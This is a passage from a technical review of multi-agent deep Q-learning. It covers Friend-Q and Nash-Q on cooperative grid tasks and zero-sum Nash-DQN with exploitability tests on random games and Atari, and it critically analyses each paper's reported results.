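| Independent DQN | r + γ max over a₁′ of Q₁(s′, a₁′) | One per agent, over its own actions |
| Central controller | r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) | One in total, over joint actions |
| Friend-Q | r + γ max over a′ of Q₁(s′, a′) | One per agent, over joint actions |
| Nash-Q | r + γ Q₁(s′, a\*) | One per agent, over joint actions |

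In the last row, a\* is the joint action that the equilibrium solver returns when given Q₁(s′, ·) and Q₂(s′, ·) as the two agents' payoffs.

The central controller and Friend-Q have almost the same formula but choose actions differently. The controller uses its single network to find the best joint action and moves both agents. In Friend-Q, which applies Littman's friend rule with networks, each agent plays its part of the best joint action in its own network, so the agents can follow different plans if their networks have different best joint actions.

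Nash-Q is meant to prevent this by using both networks, so each agent needs access to the other's parameters. Adams and colleagues also describe a version for agents without that access, in which an agent runs its own network from the other agent's point of view and treats the output as the other's payoffs.

All the networks are small. The standard one has three fully connected layers and takes only a few numbers as input, such as the agents' rows and columns. The joint-action versions have one output for each joint action, or 16 when each agent has four moves and 25 when each has five. Every method uses the same training settings, including a replay buffer of a million transitions, batches of 128, a discount factor of 0.95, and an exploration rate that falls from 1 to 0.1.

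### The Warehouse and Sync tasks

In the Warehouse task, two shelves stand in opposite corners of a grid and a box appears on one of them. An agent that carries the box to the centre earns a reward of 10, and the next box appears on the opposite shelf. A sensible pair will therefore have one agent wait at the empty shelf while the other delivers. An episode ends after four deliveries or 100 steps. A single agent could do the whole job slowly, so coordination helps but isn't essential.

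In Sync, a stricter task, two agents start in random cells on a 5 × 5 grid and must reach the top-left and bottom-right corners in the same step. Success earns a reward of 100. If one agent reaches a corner while the other corner is still empty, the episode ends and both get nothing. Each agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, so an agent that arrives early can wait next to its corner. Perfect play takes about four steps on average.

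Adams and colleagues built a third environment as well, in which predators chase prey, but they left its results out to save space.

### Rules for several equilibria and for none

The solver here looks only for pure equilibria, in which every agent plays one definite action, whereas Hu and Wellman's agents could use solvers that return randomised strategies. The solver marks agent 1's highest payoff in each column of the payoff table and agent 2's highest payoff in each row. Any cell with both marks is an equilibrium. The search takes almost no time on a table of 16 or 25 cells, but it may find several equilibria or none.

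A poster accompanying the paper includes a worked example. Agent 1 chooses the row and agent 2 the column, and each cell lists agent 1's payoff, then agent 2's.

| | Up | Right | Down | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 2 | 1, 8 | 10, 3 | 10, 6 |
| **Right** | 2, 10 | 2, 12 | 9, 4 | 11, 8 |
| **Down** | 0, 4 | 1, 0 | 8, 1 | 20, 11 |
| **Left** | 3, 6 | 0, 9 | 10, 3 | 17, 7 |

There are two pure equilibria. If both agents go right, they get 2 and 12. If agent 1 goes down and agent 2 goes left, they get 20 and 11.

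Adams and colleagues tried two rules for this situation. Under the greedy rule, each agent plays its part of the equilibrium it likes best. Agent 1 goes down for the equilibrium worth 20 to it, while agent 2 goes right for the one worth 12 to it. Together these actions give them 1 and 0, which is not an equilibrium and is nearly the worst outcome in the table. Under the largest-sum rule, both agents play the equilibrium with the higher total (31 rather than 14), so they get 20 and 11. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that Nash-Q can diverge when agents select different equilibria for their updates, as they can under the greedy rule.

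Two more rules cover states without a pure equilibrium. An agent can take its part of the joint action with the highest value in its own network. Alternatively, it can assume the other agent is equally likely to play any action and choose the action with the highest average value.

The averaging rule works poorly in Sync. Suppose each agent is one step from its corner, and only one of its five actions moves it into the corner. If both go in now, they earn 100. If only one does, they earn nothing. If neither does, they can still succeed a step or two later, which is worth between 90 and 95. With a partner that picks at random, going in is worth 100 × 1/5 = 20 on average, while staying out is worth at least 90 × 4/5 = 72. Agents that follow the rule will therefore stay outside their corners.

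A solver that allowed randomised strategies would never need either fallback, because Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists. It might not help much when agents share a reward, though, because agents that randomise independently will sometimes choose incompatible actions.

### What the agents achieved

Adams and colleagues evaluated each method on episodes with random starting positions.

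| Method | Warehouse reward | Warehouse steps | Sync reward | Sync steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent DQN | 8.8 | 61 | 73.3 | 5 |
| Central controller | 9.6 | 59 | 71.5 | 7 |
| Friend-Q | 0.82 | 100 | 5.0 | 21 |
| Nash-Q | 0.11 | 100 | 0.29 | 59 |

The rewards in these columns must be discounted returns, although they aren't labelled as discounted. In Warehouse, the independent learners took 61 steps on average with a limit of 100, so at least 39 per cent of their episodes must have ended early with four deliveries. At 10 per delivery, those episodes alone would bring the undiscounted average to at least 15.6, well above the reported 8.8. With discounting, deliveries at steps 15, 30, 45 and 60 are worth about 8.2 in total, close to the reported figure.

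In Sync, a success after five steps is worth only about 77, so the independent learners' average of 73.3, with a standard deviation of 23.3, implies that they succeeded in at least 91 per cent of episodes rather than 73 per cent. The central controller succeeded in at least 93 per cent but scored slightly lower because it took seven steps instead of five. Adams and colleagues attribute the extra steps to the larger number of outputs it had to train. By the same arithmetic, Friend-Q succeeded in roughly one episode in 18, mostly when the agents happened to start near the right corners, and Nash-Q succeeded in about one in 300.

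In theory, independent learners cannot be relied on to do this well. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) analyses a cooperative game in which independent learners that keep exploring settle on an equilibrium worth 3 instead of one worth 4, because the worse equilibrium is more robust to a partner's mistakes. More data or a larger network doesn't fix this. Sync may have avoided the problem because it offers no safe, smaller reward. Agents that never enter the corners earn nothing, so two learners that occasionally reach the reward by chance have a clear incentive to move towards it.

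In Warehouse, Adams and colleagues also trained independent learners that were each rewarded only for their own deliveries. These agents finished in 52 steps instead of 61, and needed 2.1 million training steps instead of 2.7 million. With a shared reward, an agent is also rewarded when its partner delivers a box, regardless of what the agent itself was doing, which makes it harder for the agent to learn which of its own actions were useful.

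Changing the rules for choosing an equilibrium did nothing for Nash-Q on Sync.

| Several equilibria | No equilibrium | Sync reward |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | Best average | 0.29 |
| Largest sum | Own highest value | 0.85 |
| Greedy | Best average | 1.1 |
| Greedy | Own highest value | 0.33 |

The best combination succeeded in just over 1 per cent of episodes. The rankings were also inconsistent, as the averaging rule did worse than the alternative when paired with the largest-sum rule but better when paired with the greedy rule. With so few successes, a handful of lucky episodes determined the rankings, so they are not evidence that any rule is better.

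### A shared network and a split one

Two attempts to improve the other methods also failed. In one, both independent learners sent all their experience to a shared replay buffer and collected the latest weights from a shared network every 10,000 updates. Adams and colleagues expected this to speed up learning because the pooled experience would be more varied. On Sync, however, the average reward fell from 73.3 to 0.0 and episodes ran to the full 100 steps. Since an episode ends as soon as either agent enters a corner, the agents were almost never reaching one.

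This result surprised Adams and colleagues, who could only guess at the reason. Each step of the game gives the shared network two training examples, one from each agent's viewpoint, and they suspect that these mirrored examples interfered with its training. This explanation is not very convincing, because the network receives each agent's own position first, so the two examples are different and equally valid. A programming error or a badly tuned setting would also explain why the agents stopped reaching the corners altogether.

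The other attempt changed the central controller's network. The modified network processes each agent's location separately, combines the two into a joint representation, and adds that to the representation of one agent alone. The idea comes from residual networks, in which a layer learns a correction to its input instead of a new output. Coordination would then be a correction to what an agent would do alone. On Sync, the change reduced the reward from 71.5 to 6.5, even though the modified network trained for a million steps instead of 350,000.

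Episodes with the split network lasted only six steps on average, so the agents reached the corners quickly but seldom together. Adams and colleagues blame the single layer that combined the two locations, since the standard network passes them through three. Sync is also a hard test of the idea, because when one agent is next to a corner, entering it is worth 100 or nothing depending entirely on where the other agent is, so the "correction" makes up most of the value. Adams and colleagues suggest keeping the standard network and adding a shortcut for the agent's own location, which seems a better way to test the principle.

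### Equally good moves are mostly harmless

Adams and colleagues attribute Nash-Q's failure to the number of equally good moves. An agent heading from the middle of the board to the top-left corner can go up or left with the same effect, so many states have several equilibria. They read Hu and Wellman's theorem as requiring a single best joint action in every state, which grid worlds rarely have.

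However, the theorem permits ties, and any game with a shared reward meets its condition as long as the agents always compute their targets from one of the best joint actions.

Such ties also do little harm during play. Suppose agent 1 needs to go up and left, while agent 2 needs to go down and right. Either of agent 1's useful moves works with either of agent 2's, so there are four good joint actions. If the agents pick different equilibria, their combined actions still form an equilibrium with the same value.

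Ties between equally good joint actions cause trouble when one agent's action from one doesn't work with the other agent's action from another, as in the left-right game. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the mirror image of that game, the XOR game, in which two agents earn a reward only if they choose different actions. Sync contains the same difficulty in the choice of corners. If both agents are equally far from the top-left corner, it doesn't matter which one goes there, as long as they don't both go. Such ties occur in 10 to 14 per cent of random starting positions, depending on whether the agents may start in the same cell. This is often enough to lower the score of agents that choose separately, but it can't explain a failure in 299 episodes out of 300.

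The largest-sum rule should also handle these cases, as long as both agents apply it to the same pair of networks, because both then compute the same totals and choose the same corners. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) used such a rule with tables. Its agents played a repeated Stag Hunt, where both players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player that tries it alone gets little. Nash-Q with this rule achieved the target of sustained cooperation in essentially every test episode. It did not finish on any of the seven other tasks within 96 hours, so the evidence comes from one small game.

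### Two networks turn one game into two

Adams and colleagues needed rules for states without an equilibrium, which is puzzling. When two agents have identical payoffs, the cell with the highest value is always a pure equilibrium, since neither agent can improve on it. *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini, 2022) gives a formula for the average number of pure equilibria in randomly drawn games. With identical payoffs, the average is 16/7, or about 2.3, in a 4 × 4 game and 25/9, or about 2.8, in a 5 × 5 game. If the two agents' payoffs are unrelated, the average falls to 1 for either size. About 28 per cent of 5 × 5 games then have no pure equilibrium.

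So in a task with a shared reward, a stage game can lack a pure equilibrium only if the two networks give different estimates of the same value. The errors can be small. Suppose each of the four good joint actions in the example is really worth 77. Each cell below gives agent 1's estimate, then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 goes down | Agent 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes up** | 78, 76 | 76, 78 |
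| **Agent 1 goes left** | 76, 78 | 78, 76 |

Every estimate is within 1 of the true value, but there is no pure equilibrium, because for each joint action one of the agents would rather switch. If the errors are independent, this happens in one out of eight such cases. It does no harm here, because any of the four joint actions will do. Errors become a problem when they exceed the value lost by wasting a step, which lowers the value from 77 to about 73. Standing still can then look like the better move, and a pair that wastes a step often enough will not reach the goal.

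Experiments on Atari games suggest that separately trained networks can differ by much more than this. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of DQNs on identical batches in the same order, but with different initial weights. Only one network in each pair, the active network, chose the actions that generated the data. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of states, on average across 57 games. Their value estimates were similar for the actions that the active network usually chose, but less closely related for the others.

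An equilibrium solver relies more on the value estimates for alternative actions than a learner that only takes a maximum does. To check that a joint action is an equilibrium, the solver has to compare it with every action either agent could switch to, including some the agents rarely try.

The estimates also change quickly. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that a single update typically changes a DQN's preferred action in about 10 per cent of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates this would take, the median guess was 1,000. A training method that widened the gap in value between the best action and the others substantially reduced the changes, which suggests that close values are partly responsible. Close values are common in grid worlds, since a wasted step reduces the return by only 5 per cent when the discount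 factor is 0.95.

These percentages won't carry over directly to Adams and colleagues' results, because their networks were far smaller than those used for Atari and both agents helped to generate the data. Schaul and colleagues also found far fewer changes when they used a linear model instead of a deep network. Still, disagreement between networks would explain the states without equilibria, which ties alone cannot explain.

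### How disagreement could spoil the targets

The average Q-values suggest that Friend-Q and Nash-Q failed in different ways. Friend-Q greatly overestimated its agents' rewards, with average Q-values of 7.5 in Warehouse, where they earned 0.82, and 14.8 in Sync, where they earned 5.0. Nash-Q's average Q-values were 0.11 in Warehouse and about zero in Sync.

Friend-Q is optimistic because its target assumes that the partner will always play its part in the best joint action. An ordinary DQN corrects an estimate that is too high by trying the action and getting a worse result than it predicted. Ostrovski and colleagues identify the loss of this correction as a central problem for networks that learn from data they didn't generate. A Friend-Q agent partly has this problem. If it overrates a joint action, it plays its own part, but the partner may play something else. The value of the overrated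 joint action then stays too high until random exploration happens to produce that action.

Nash-Q seems to have had the opposite problem. In a method that takes a maximum, the reward from one lucky success raises the value of the state before it, then the one before that, and so on back to the start. Nash-Q instead passes back the value of the joint action its solver returns, which may not be the highest. If only one of the two networks has learned that a joint action leads to the reward, the solver may well return a different one, and Nash-Q then passes back a value near zero.

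As a rough illustration, suppose the solver picks the right joint action in 80 per cent of states and any other choice passes back no value. Five steps back from the reward, only 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, of the value is left, even before discounting. Smaller values are also closer together, so the same estimation errors lead to more wrong choices, which shrink the values further, plausibly to zero.

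No experiment in the paper distinguishes this explanation from an ordinary programming mistake, but the poster gives some evidence that Nash-Q had a problem of its own. It reports results from an earlier version of the Warehouse task, before Adams and colleagues changed it to require more coordination. Friend-Q earned an average reward of 12, the same as the central controller, although it took 25 steps and the controller took 17. Two separate networks could therefore match the controller's reward when a mismatch did little harm. Nash-Q diverged even on this easier version, after two million iterations. The poster describes its convergence as "NP-hard", a term for problems with no known fast algorithm, but the solver only had to compare the entries in a 4 × 4 table.

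An obvious test would be to have both agents read their payoffs from one network. The payoffs would then be identical, so every state would have a pure equilibrium and the largest-sum rule would always choose the highest value. Adalat and colleagues prove that tabular Nash-Q converges in games with a fixed time limit if, among other conditions, small errors in the payoffs cause only small changes in the value of the selected equilibrium. A single shared table meets that condition under the largest-sum rule, because changing every entry by at most 1 changes the maximum by at most 1. Adams and colleagues tried a shared network only with independent learners, which don't compute equilibria.

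With a single network and the largest-sum rule, Nash-Q has the same training target as the central controller, which scored 9.6 and 71.5. The agents could also use the controller's network to coordinate without a central machine, communication, or computing an equilibrium. Both see the full state in these tasks, so each can run a copy of the trained network, find the best joint action with the same tie-breaking rule, and take its own part of that action.

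### Comparing the claims with the tables

Adams and colleagues trained only two agents, with 16 or 25 joint actions, so their experiments don't test the exponential growth in joint actions that they set out to address. Independent learners, which do nothing to correct for non-stationarity, also outperformed both of the decentralised methods designed to address it.

According to the abstract, Friend-Q shows signs of converging to the central controller. In the final results, it reached 9 per cent of the controller's reward in Warehouse and 7 per cent in Sync. The earlier Warehouse results on the poster support the claim much better, but only for a task that needed less coordination. Nash-Q never converged, so the claim that Friend-Q converges faster than Nash-Q is true only in a limited sense.

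Some details of the experiments are uncertain. The description of Warehouse gives a 7 × 7 grid, while the results are for an 11 × 11 grid. The number of evaluation episodes is 1,000 in the text and 2,000 in the list of settings. One table lists a convergence time of 350,000 steps for the shared network, although according to the text it did not converge. A reward of 0.29 is a failure regardless of these discrepancies, but the grid size matters for comparing the two versions of Warehouse. If the earlier grid was smaller, Friend-Q's later failure may be partly due to the longer distances.

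The tables also give a single result for each method, and the standard deviations appear to describe variation between episodes, not between training runs. The difference between 73.3 and 71.5 on Sync could easily reverse in another run, but the gap between those scores and Nash-Q's is far too large to do so. The results are good evidence that this implementation of Nash-Q didn't work, but much weaker evidence that no implementation would. The paper's independent learners are also not an especially demanding baseline, since researchers later developed stronger methods for cooperative tasks, including some that learned StarCraft combat without an equilibrium solver.

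### Two robot arms and a pot

A 2024 project had more success with a similar combination, training DQNs for two robot arms that lift a pot together. The networks estimate a vector of Q-values, one for each agent, and can learn under three selection rules, called Max, Nash and Maximin. The researchers reported that the approach was effective on this task.

The 4 × 4 table above shows how much such a choice can affect payoffs. Under a greedy rule, each agent picks the action that could give it the highest payoff, so agent 1 goes down, agent 2 goes right, and they get 1 and 0. The better Nash equilibrium gives them 20 and 11. Under a maximin rule, each agent picks the action with the best worst case. Agent 1 goes right, which guarantees it at least 2, and agent 2 goes left, which guarantees it at least 6. They get 11 and 8, far more than under the greedy rule, and neither has to predict which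 equilibrium the other will choose.

The robot arms are evidence that DQN and equilibrium selection can work together in a cooperative task, so the failure in the grid worlds need not be inherent in the combination. They are weaker evidence for Nash selection in particular. Two arms lifting one pot share a goal. If they also receive the same reward and their networks agree, the joint action with the highest value is already the best Nash equilibrium, so finding it only requires taking a maximum.

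## Two-player zero-sum video games

Choosing the joint action with the highest value works when agents share a reward, but it fails in a zero-sum game, where the best joint action for one agent is the worst for its opponent. Ding, Su and colleagues (2022) combined DQN with equilibrium computation for such games, including two-player versions of Atari games such as Pong and Boxing, in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*. Their zero-sum Nash-DQN worked much better than Nash-Q did in the grid worlds, although some of its scores appear inflated.

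The goal is a policy that an opponent cannot exploit, even after studying it for a long time. Ding and colleagues note that, outside poker, researchers have mostly judged game-playing systems by their results against fixed programs, average human players, or experts who get only a few attempts. A system can pass these tests and still have a weakness that a persistent opponent would find.

### One network for both players

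In a zero-sum game, player 2's payoffs are the negatives of player 1's, so one network can represent the whole stage game. For each state s, it outputs a matrix of player 1's values Q(s, a, b), with a row for each of player 1's actions a and a column for each of player 2's actions b. Using one network also prevents the conflicting estimates of the same reward that Adams and colleagues' two networks could give.

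Training works as follows.

1. Start with an empty replay buffer, a Q-network with random weights, and a target network with the same weights.
2. In each state s, both players act at random with probability ε. Otherwise, the solver finds an equilibrium of the Q-network's matrix for s, and each player draws an action from its own part of that equilibrium.
3. Store the state, both actions, player 1's reward and the next state in the buffer.
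4. Draw a random batch from the buffer. For each stored transition, the solver finds an equilibrium (μ, ν) of the target network's matrix for the next state s′. The training target is y = r + γ Σ μ(a′) ν(b′) Q(s′, a′, b′), where the sum runs over all joint actions. If the game ended at s′, the target is just r.
5. Adjust the Q-network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a, b) and y.
6. After a fixed number of updates (1,000 in the experiments), copy the Q-network's weights to the target network.

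The solver uses the latest estimates to choose actions and older estimates to compute training targets. The older estimates change only at step 6, a delayed update also used in single-agent DQN.

Unlike Adams and colleagues' solver, this one can return randomised strategies, which matter more when players' interests conflict. The method learns from sampled transitions, so it doesn't need to be given the rules of the game. Deep Nash Value Iteration, a similarly named method for the board game Diplomacy, does need them.

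### Solving the matrix with a linear program

Player 1's half of the equilibrium is the solution to a linear program. The unknowns are the probabilities P(a) of its actions and a number v, the average payoff it can guarantee itself:

maximise v, subject to Σ P(a) Q(s, a, b) ≥ v for every opposing action b

with the sum over player 1's actions a. The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. There is one constraint for each opposing action, so v can't exceed the average payoff against the most damaging reply.

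The 2 × 2 matrix from the discussion of minimax-Q shows how this works.

| Payoff to player 1 | Player 2's first action | Player 2's second action |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's first action | 3 | −1 |
| Player 1's second action | −1 | 1 |

If player 1 plays its first action with probability p, it earns 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 on average against player 2's first action, and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against the second. Raising p increases the first amount and lowers the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at p = 1/3, which gives v = 1/3.

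Player 2 solves the corresponding program, minimising the most that player 1 can earn. It also plays its first action with probability 1/3, and the value is again 1/3. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the two programs have the same value. Neither program includes the other player's strategy, so the players can solve them separately, and any solution to one forms an equilibrium with any solution to the other. Zero-sum games therefore avoid the equilibrium selection problem that arises in Nash Q-learning.

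Suppose this matrix is the target network's output for the next state, the reward is 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. The training target is 0.99 × 1/3 = 0.33. Taking the maximum, as Friend-Q does, would give 0.99 × 3 = 2.97. This larger target assumes that player 2 will choose its first action and lose 3, even though its second action would gain it 1.

The solver has to be reliable as well as fast, because a network may produce any matrix. Ding and colleagues compared several software packages on 1,000 random 6 × 6 zero-sum games, using a laptop without a graphics processor.

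| Solver | Seconds per game | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| ECOS | 0.0015 | None reported |
| Nashpy, one equilibrium | 0.0016 | Fails on some degenerate matrices |
| Multiplicative weights, one game at a time | 0.008 | Less accurate |
| CVXPY | 0.009 | Slower |
| Gurobipy | 0.01 | Fails on some matrices |
| PuLP | 0.020 | Slower |
| Nashpy, all equilibria | 0.751 | Far slower |

They chose ECOS, a package for convex optimisation, which includes linear programming. Multiplicative weights is an iterative method that shifts probability towards the actions that do best against the opponent's current strategy. It can process a batch of games in parallel and may then be faster than ECOS, but only if it stops after a few iterations, and stopping early makes it less accurate. Accuracy proved critical, especially in long video games.

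With a batch of 128, one step of play followed by one update requires solving 129 games, which takes about 0.19 seconds at the laptop's speed of 1.5 milliseconds per game. Training lasted 50,000 episodes of up to 300 steps, or up to 15 million steps in total. Solving the games one at a time at that speed would take up to about a month. The experiments ran on a server with 192 processor cores, but Ding and colleagues still list the amount of computation the solver requires as a limitation.

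### Training against an exploiter

When zero-sum Nash-DQN explores, both players act at random in the same step. This produces many isolated mistakes but few long stretches in which one player tries something unusual while the other keeps playing well. Some weaknesses appear only in such stretches. For example, a boxer may be vulnerable from behind, but an opponent needs many deliberate steps to get there.

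A variant of the method adds an exploiter, an opponent with its own network that learns to beat the main agent. The main agent still plays its part of the equilibrium. The exploiter looks at the main agent's current strategy μ and picks the action b that minimises

Σ μ(a) Q̃(s, a, b)

where Q̃ is the exploiter's network and the sum runs over the main agent's actions. Suppose that Q̃ gives the 2 × 2 matrix above and the main agent plays both actions equally often. The exploiter's first action would let the main agent earn 1 on average, and its second would hold the main agent to 0, so it chooses the second.

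The exploiter's training target also differs:

ỹ = r + γ min over b′ of Σ μ(a′) Q̃(s′, a′, b′)

Here μ is the main agent's equilibrium strategy at the next state. The main network estimates values when both players follow the equilibrium, while the exploiter's network estimates values when the main agent faces its most damaging opponent. The main agent's training target stays the same, and the exploiter influences the main agent only by changing which situations enter the replay buffer.

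Earlier proofs guarantee that both methods find an approximate equilibrium when they use tables and explore by favouring actions whose values are still uncertain. The number of steps needed grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. The guarantee does not cover the experiments, which used neural networks and random exploration.

### Measuring exploitability

The exploitability of a policy is the amount it loses, compared with equilibrium play, when it faces a best response. For player 1's policy μ it is

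V\*(s₁) − V(s₁; μ, best response to μ)

where s₁ is the starting state and V\* is the equilibrium value. In the 2 × 2 game, V\* is 1/3. A player that uses both actions equally often earns 0 against the best reply, so its exploitability is 1/3. A player that always uses its first action earns −1, so its exploitability is 4/3. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of exactly 0, and no strategy can have less.

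A computer can calculate the best response to a policy exactly in a small game with known rules. For video games, Ding and colleagues estimate it by freezing the policy and training a new DQN against it, which is an ordinary single-agent problem because the frozen policy does not change. Their estimate is the new DQN's highest reward after averaging over neighbouring episodes to remove noise. All six games are symmetric, so their equilibrium value is 0 and any positive reward means the new DQN found a weakness in the policy. Littman used the same idea when he tested minimax-Q against an opponent trained to beat it.

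### Random games

The experiments compare the two new methods with four others, all of which use DQN to learn best responses.

- In self-play, the agents take turns learning a best response to the other's latest policy.
- In fictitious self-play, each agent learns a best response to an equal mixture of the opponent's past policies.
- Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which Heinrich and Silver introduced in 2016, trains a second network to imitate an agent's past behaviour, and the opponent learns a best response to that network.
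- Policy space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps a growing set of policies for each player, computes an equilibrium mixture of them, and adds a best response to that mixture.

These methods treat a whole policy as a single move in one large game. In a game with six states, six steps and six actions per player, a deterministic policy picks one action for each of the 36 combinations of state and step, so each player has 6³⁶, or about 10²⁸, such policies. Nash-DQN instead works with individual states and treats the same game as 36 matrices of size 6 × 6.

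Ding and colleagues randomly generated a game of this size and a smaller one with three states, three steps and three actions per player. They first ran tabular versions of the methods and computed exploitability exactly. The two new methods reduced exploitability faster than self-play, fictitious self-play and tabular PSRO, especially in the larger game.

They then repeated the comparison with neural networks, training each method for 50,000 episodes and a new opponent for 30,000 more. Random games are not symmetric, so the opponent's reward includes what it would earn at equilibrium. Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers the same experiments, subtracts this amount and gives the following estimates of exploitability.

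| Method | Smaller game | Larger game |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.448 | 1.239 |
| Fictitious self-play | 0.379 | 0.694 |
| NFSP | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| PSRO | 0.134 | 0.569 |
| Zero-sum Nash-DQN | 0.096 | 0.017 |
| Zero-sum Nash-DQN with exploiter | 0.020 | 0.071 |
| True equilibrium | −0.027 | −0.082 |

The last row checks the accuracy of the measurement. The true equilibrium has an exploitability of 0, and the estimates are within 0.1 of that, so a fresh DQN measures exploitability fairly accurately in games this small.

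Zero-sum Nash-DQN clearly beat all four older methods in the larger game. Its lead over PSRO in the smaller game is less certain. Their average rewards differ by only 0.04, and each average has a standard error of about 0.03, even with 1,000 episodes, because rewards varied so much from episode to episode. But zero-sum Nash-DQN learned faster. After 10,000 episodes, its exploitability in the smaller game was 0.11, while PSRO's was 0.37.

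### Six video games

The video games are Slime Volleyball, a simple volleyball game, and five Atari games: Pong, Tennis, Boxing, Double Dunk and Surround. Double Dunk is two-on-two basketball, and in Surround each player leaves a trail and tries to trap the other. The table gives the fresh DQN's best reward against each method after 10,000 episodes of training, so a lower number is better for the method.

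| Game | Self-play | Fictitious self-play | NFSP | PSRO | Zero-sum Nash-DQN | With exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slime Volleyball | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Boxing | 68.89 | 89.30 | 27.63 | 85.20 | −74.57 | 36.92 |
| Double Dunk | 5.75 | 6.03 | 2.61 | 6.95 | −0.25 | 1.76 |
| Pong | 4.84 | 5.34 | 3.59 | 5.02 | −1.72 | 0.43 |
| Tennis | 4.35 | 2.87 | 3.11 | 3.48 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
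| Surround | 1.64 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 1.71 | 1.03 | 1.33 |

Zero-sum Nash-DQN has the lowest score in all five Atari games. In Pong, the fresh DQN gained 3.59 points against NFSP, the best of the older methods, but lost by 1.72 against zero-sum Nash-DQN. Zero-sum Nash-DQN's Atari scores were negative except in Surround, where it was still the hardest to exploit but conceded 1.03, not much less than NFSP's 1.32. Ding and colleagues think that Surround needs better exploration. They also say that the method kept its opponent's reward at or below zero in the five other games, which doesn't match the 0.20 for Slime Volleyball. With a standard deviation of 0.71, that score isn't evidence of a real weakness or of an advantage over self-play or PSRO.

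Boxing shows exploitation most clearly. Self-play sometimes produced a boxer that hid in a corner and avoided all contact, which can work against an average opponent that never learns to find it. The fresh DQN learned to reach the corner and then scored heavily. Agents trained with either new method usually approached their opponent and fought, and coped with opponents that tried to get around them.

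Surprisingly, the variant with an exploiter scored worse than plain zero-sum Nash-DQN in every Atari game, and in Boxing it was easier to exploit than NFSP. One possible reason is that the exploiter's play narrowed the range of situations in the replay buffer, but the experiments don't test this.

### How far to trust the scores

Several of the best scores in the table are negative, but true exploitability cannot be, because in a symmetric game an opponent could break even on average by copying the frozen policy. The fresh DQN lost to zero-sum Nash-DQN by about 75 points in Boxing, so it fell at least that far short of a best response. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their exploiters are weaker than the theoretical ideal, and take the negative scores as a sign that the policies are extremely hard to exploit. The scores show that a DQN trained for 10,000 episodes can't exploit these policies,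 but a weak exploiter understates exploitability, and a stronger one might still win.

To check this, Ding and colleagues trained the fresh opponents for 50,000 episodes, as many as the original agents had received. Policies from the two new methods remained hard to exploit in four of the five games retested, but the longer training exposed weaknesses in Double Dunk. Ding and colleagues suggest that Double Dunk requires more training because each player controls a team of two.

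The comparison between methods is more convincing than the individual scores. The same kind of opponent, with the same amount of training, found large weaknesses in all four older methods in most of the Atari games. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from computing equilibria, because the exploration rate also fell 50 times more slowly in the two new methods than in the older ones. The stated reason is that self-play, fictitious self-play and PSRO restart exploration each time they learn a new best response, so each round needs a faster schedule. That is reasonable, but running zero-sum Nash-DQN with the faster schedule would have helped to separate the two effects.

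The games were also easier than ordinary Atari play. The agents received the contents of the console's memory instead of the screen image, so they didn't have to learn to recognise the ball or the opponent. Episodes stopped after 300 steps, which leaves less time for a small weakness to lead to a large loss. Only Boxing was also tested at full length, and the fresh DQN still earned no positive reward against zero-sum Nash-DQN.

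The reporting is also inconsistent. The main text says the scores come from the best model for each method and game, but the appendix says they are averages over all runs. The main text mentions five training runs per method, while the appendix shows three. Ding's thesis gives different scores again, with zero-sum Nash-DQN at −3.34 instead of −1.72 in Pong and 0.90 instead of 1.03 in Surround. NFSP's score in Double Dunk changes even more, from 2.61 to 0.45. In each version, zero-sum Nash-DQN beats all four older methods in every Atari game, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

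### Fighting games on the screen

The thesis adds a table-based version of Nash Q-learning with an exploiter, and a chapter on a harder set of games, fighting games such as *Street Fighter II*. Ding and colleagues developed a platform called FightLadder for testing agents on these games. The agents see the screen as a human player would, and must handle timing, counter-attacks and special moves that require a precise sequence of buttons. Ding writes that existing methods still have limited success in competitive games that combine visual input with so many possible strategies.

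The platform's standard methods include fictitious self-play, PSRO and league training, which trains a large pool of agents against one another. They don't include zero-sum Nash-DQN, so whether its success with Atari memory as input carries over to this harder problem is untested. The controls would be one obstacle, because twelve on-off buttons give each player 4,096 combinations and the payoff matrix almost 17 million entries. But many combinations do nothing useful, and the platform also offers a much smaller list of moves.

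FightLadder also partly addresses the weakness in the exploitability test. Ding notes that a trained exploiter can reveal only what its learning algorithm can find, so the platform lets people play against the agents and look for weaknesses themselves.

### The earlier Minimax-DQN

Zero-sum Nash-DQN is essentially the same algorithm as Minimax-DQN, which Fan, Wang and colleagues had already described in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (2020), although Ding and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally proposed zero-sum Nash-DQN before. Minimax-DQN has a replay buffer, a target network and the same training target, which it also computes by linear programming. Fan and colleagues analysed the method mathematically, and Ding and colleagues tested it on games.

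The analysis covers a simplified version that works in rounds. In each round, the algorithm collects a fresh set of n transitions, computes a target for each one from the previous round's network, and fits a new network to those targets. Fan and colleagues make four main assumptions:

- The transitions are independent samples from a fixed distribution, instead of correlated experience from a replay buffer.
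- That distribution covers every situation that any pair of policies could reach reasonably well.
- The correct targets vary smoothly with the state, which holds if rewards and transitions are smooth enough.
- Each round finds the best possible fit, although in practice training a neural network may stop at a worse one.

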